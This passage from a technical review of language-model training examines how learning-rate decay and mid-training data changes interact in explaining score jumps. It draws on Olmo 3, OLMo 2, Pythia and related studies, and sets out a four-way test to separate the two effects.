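### Olmo 3 and other recent models

Ettinger and colleagues followed a similar plan for Olmo 3. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule down to about a tenth of its peak, which it reached after 5.9 trillion tokens in the 7B model and 5.5 trillion in the 32B. Each model then trained on 100 billion tokens from a new mixture: about 28% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning, 6% instructions and 5% text from PDFs.

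To choose the datasets, they ran short learning-rate decays on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the results with a decay on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The learning rate falls in both runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts added 3 points on MMLU. Questions about Wikipedia passages added nearly 2 points on tasks where the model generates its answer.

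For the mathematics datasets, however, the baseline was the checkpoint before the learning rate decayed. The 38.2-point gain on GSM8K from OLMo 2's mathematics data therefore includes any effect of the decay, although the OLMo 2 results suggest that this effect is small. Llama 3's developers had earlier tested new datasets in a similar way, giving them a weight of 30% and their usual mixture 70%, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

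Ettinger and colleagues also caution that the learning rate makes scores from the middle of a run hard to interpret. With a 7B model, it is practical to anneal a copy at regular intervals and test that instead. This took too much compute for the 32B model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. Averaging approximates annealing with less compute, though it doesn't remove every fluctuation.

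More things changed at once when *ZGCM-1* (2026), a 7B model with public checkpoints, went from pretraining to mid-training. The learning rate stayed at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the 4.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, then at 10⁻⁴ for the 600 billion tokens of mid-training. The mid-training data had more reasoning, instructions and records of software agents at work, and the longest passages grew from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens.

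Changes in the data could also have affected when skills appeared during ZGCM-1's pretraining, even though the learning rate was constant. In the first trillion tokens, the developers presented general text in order of increasing vocabulary difficulty and mixed in code and mathematics separately. They then increased the share of code and mathematics. A skill that appeared after either change might have appeared earlier if the model had seen the relevant text sooner.

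Developers sometimes interpret such changes differently. In the *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) run, the learning rate began to fall, the data changed and the passages became longer all at once, and the training loss dropped. The developers concluded that they couldn't tell from the loss curve how much each change contributed. *MiniLingua* (2025) attributes a similar drop to high-quality data, although the learning rate began falling to zero at the same time.

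Another problem with training loss at such a boundary is that it can fall just because the new text is easier to predict, even if the model hasn't improved. Measuring loss on the same test text before and after the boundary avoids this.

### The four-way test

To separate the two causes, researchers would take one checkpoint and continue training it in four ways, with the same number of tokens in each. Suppose the checkpoint scores 50 on a test, and the four branches finish with these invented scores:

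| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 51 | 55 |
| Rate falls to zero | 54 | 64 |

The extra training alone adds 1 point. Compared with that branch, the falling rate adds 3 points and the new data add 4. If the effects were independent, the two together would add 7 points and give a score of 58. The actual score is 64, so there is an interaction of 6 points:

interaction = 64 − 54 − 55 + 51 = 6

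New data add 4 points when the learning rate is constant but 10 when it is falling. Because the effect of the data depends so much on the learning rate, their share of the total 13-point gain has no single value: it is 31% or 77%, depending on which branch is the baseline.

A fair test would also keep the batch size and passage length the same in every branch and leave out weight averaging. Running several seeds per branch would show whether the interaction is larger than the normal variation between runs.

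### Studies that ran part of the test

Walsh and colleagues covered only the bottom row of the table, since they trained every mixture with a falling learning rate. Li and colleagues came closer to a full test. They trained models with either a cosine or a warmup-stable-decay schedule, and in some runs they increased the share of curated data over the final tenth of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the curated data gave the best average score, 38.10. Under the cosine schedule, the curated data slightly lowered the score.

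The effect of the data changes direction between the two schedules. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs time to adapt to new data, and that the rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for that. In the final tenth of a cosine schedule with a floor of 10%, the rate hardly changes, but it is much lower than at the start of a warmup-stable-decay run's decay. Unlike the four-way test, this comparison therefore varies how high the rate is as well as whether it falls. The two schedules had also produced different models by the time the data changed.

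*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varied the learning rate and the timing of new data from a common checkpoint. The researchers trained a 630M-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. They either put the mathematics at the very end or introduced it earlier, mixed with more web text. Mixing gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but putting all the mathematics at the end was best when the rate was constant.

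Simple arithmetic helps to explain the reversal. Suppose that mathematics makes up 10% of the stage and the rate falls in a straight line to zero:

| Where the mathematics goes | Average rate while training on it (share of the initial rate) |
|---|---|
| The last tenth, with no web text | 5% |
| The last fifth, half web text | 10% |
| The whole stage, nine tenths web text | 50% |

If the mathematics comes last under a decaying learning rate, the model trains on it when the rate is too low to change the model much. A constant learning rate removes this disadvantage, and the model has less time to forget the mathematics than if it had come earlier.

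In the 630M model, lowering the learning rate as soon as math data was introduced led to a lower loss on math than keeping the rate constant. In the three main experiments with a larger model of a different design, the same schedule led to a higher loss than a constant rate. Both models did best when the rate stayed high at first and was lowered only during the last 10% to 40% of training on the new data. Every run had the same amount of math data, so the comparison shows how timing and learning rate interact, but not how much the math data contributed in total.

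The interaction between the learning rate and new data can be very large when the new data are scarce. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150M-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were mathematical. They found that lowering the learning rate over the last 10% of training, instead of throughout, reduced loss as much as having 28 times as much mathematical text. They measured only loss because models this small scored at chance on the corresponding tasks.

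Late data can also look more useful than it is because the model has just seen it. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished models on their own training batches. Models trained at a constant learning rate fitted the last batches especially closely, whereas models whose rate fell to zero did best on slightly earlier batches. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) used this kind of measurement to place high-quality data and found that the best place can be well before the end of training. In a four-way test, some of the benefit of new data at a constant rate could therefore be a temporary effect of recency.

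In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family on 100 billion tokens of new data, mostly about software engineering, at three constant learning rates. At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁵, the model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, fell from 79.7 to 78.8. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ it fell to 61.7. Pretraining had ended at a low rate, so the higher rate may have undone some of the benefit of annealing. It may also have made the model forget more of its mathematics. Without a comparison run on the old data, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

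### New ability, answer format or easier elicitation?

Even if new data cause a jump, the model may not have gained a new ability. Late mixtures often contain text that closely resembles the tests. OLMo 2's mixture included the GSM8K training questions and 7,924 versions of them with new numbers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, another benchmark. They also removed text that overlapped with the tests, so a higher score doesn't necessarily come from memorised answers. But practice on similar questions can teach a model the expected kind of answer as well as the mathematics.

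Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) gives an early example. Annealing on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH improved the 8B model's results on held-out questions by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, but made almost no difference to the 405B model. The larger model presumably already had the skills these questions require. The result doesn't show whether the 8B model acquired those skills during annealing or learned to use skills it already had.

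The OLMo 2 mixtures suggest that both happen. The score on the GSM8K sample was 28.5 when the new data was filtered web text without instructions, 46.0 when it included instructions but no dedicated mathematics sources, and 52.0 when it included mathematics but no instructions. Much of the difference between 28.5 and 46.0 may come from learning how to respond to a question, though instruction data can also contain worked reasoning. The sample has only 200 questions, so the difference between 46.0 and 52.0 could easily be chance.

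Li and colleagues isolated the effect of instructions more cleanly. They split one checkpoint into two branches with the same falling rate and the same curated text, then made 7% of one branch's data instructions. The changes varied widely between tests:

| Test | Without instructions | With 7% instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
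| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.2 | 57.8 |

A broad gain in knowledge probably wouldn't raise the ARC Challenge score by 17 points and lower the HellaSwag score by 5. For these two tests, Li and colleagues scored each model once by the probability of the answer's text and once by the probability of its letter, and reported the higher score. A model that became able to answer by letter could therefore score higher on ARC Challenge without learning any science.

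To look for a real gain in ability, researchers can give the checkpoints before and after mid-training the same fine-tuning and compare them. If the new data taught only a format, fine-tuning should remove most of the difference. Singhal and colleagues did this with the 30B Nemotron model. After fine-tuning on 33 billion tokens, the mid-trained version led by 8.2 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems in several programming languages. After 100 billion tokens, the lead had shrunk to 3.7 points.

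Longer fine-tuning therefore produced more than half of the apparent benefit of mid-training, and the remaining lead is better evidence of a lasting gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a related test, the lead instead grew from 0.8 to 3.8 points. Each comparison was a single run, so differences of a few points may be noise. Fine-tuning can also teach new skills, so two checkpoints that score equally after a long fine-tuning stage may not both have had the ability before it.

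### A surge that neither cause explains

Scores can also jump while the learning rate and the data mixture stay the same. Li and colleagues trained a 1.9B model with both held constant, and MMLU stayed near 26% and C-Eval near 27% for the first trillion tokens. Over the next 200 billion, MMLU rose to about 33% and C-Eval to 36%.

Li and colleagues could not explain the surge. Both scores started near chance, so the model may have been learning to answer in the required format. A cloze version of the tests could check this. Whatever the cause, a jump during the constant phase needs an explanation other than annealing.

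### What this means for Pythia

Pythia models have no separate mid-training stage and no scheduled change in the data mixture. Their learning rate follows a cosine to a tenth of its peak:

| Step | 10,000 | 71,500 | 107,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (share of peak) | 99% | 55% | 23% | 10% |

Annealing can't explain abrupt changes between the end of the warm-up and step 10,000, such as the sharp rise in agreement across a phrase, because the learning rate falls by only about 1% in that period. Earlier changes may overlap with the warm-up, when the rate is rising.

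The falling learning rate could contribute to gradual gains late in the run. In the quadratic example, the excess loss at the end would be less than a fifth of its level at step 71,500. Pythia-6.9B's factual recall rose from 77% at step 60,000 to 88% at the end, and some of that improvement might therefore come from the falling learning rate rather than from seeing more facts. But a smooth cosine schedule is unlikely to cause a jump between neighbouring checkpoints by itself.

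Learning rate schedules also complicate comparisons between model families. After 300 billion tokens, Pythia has finished training and its learning rate has fallen to 10% of its peak. OLMo 2 7B has completed only 6% of its cosine schedule by then, and its rate is still above 99% of its peak. Even if both models had learned the same amount, the OLMo checkpoint might score lower because its weights are noisier. Some skills could therefore seem to emerge later in OLMo, although nobody has measured the size of this effect.

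### Following a model across a stage boundary

In OLMo 2, weight averaging also changes the model at the stage boundary, and averaging can raise scores by itself. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging three versions of a model, mid-trained on variants of Olmo 3's mixture, produced a model that outperformed each of them.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) avoids the averaging step by following a single mid-training run for each of OLMo 2 7B and 13B. This gives a continuous series of checkpoints for each model, but the learning rate and the data still change together. Separating their effects requires a new training run that starts from the last pretraining checkpoint and decays the learning rate on the old data, and ideally the two constant-rate branches as well.

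When a skill emerges before the boundary, researchers can anneal copies of several pretraining checkpoints on the data used before the boundary and test them for the skill. If it appears in the annealed copies long before it appears in the original series, the model had probably learned much of it earlier, and the high learning rate was hiding it. Each anneal has to be short, or the copies might learn the skill during it.
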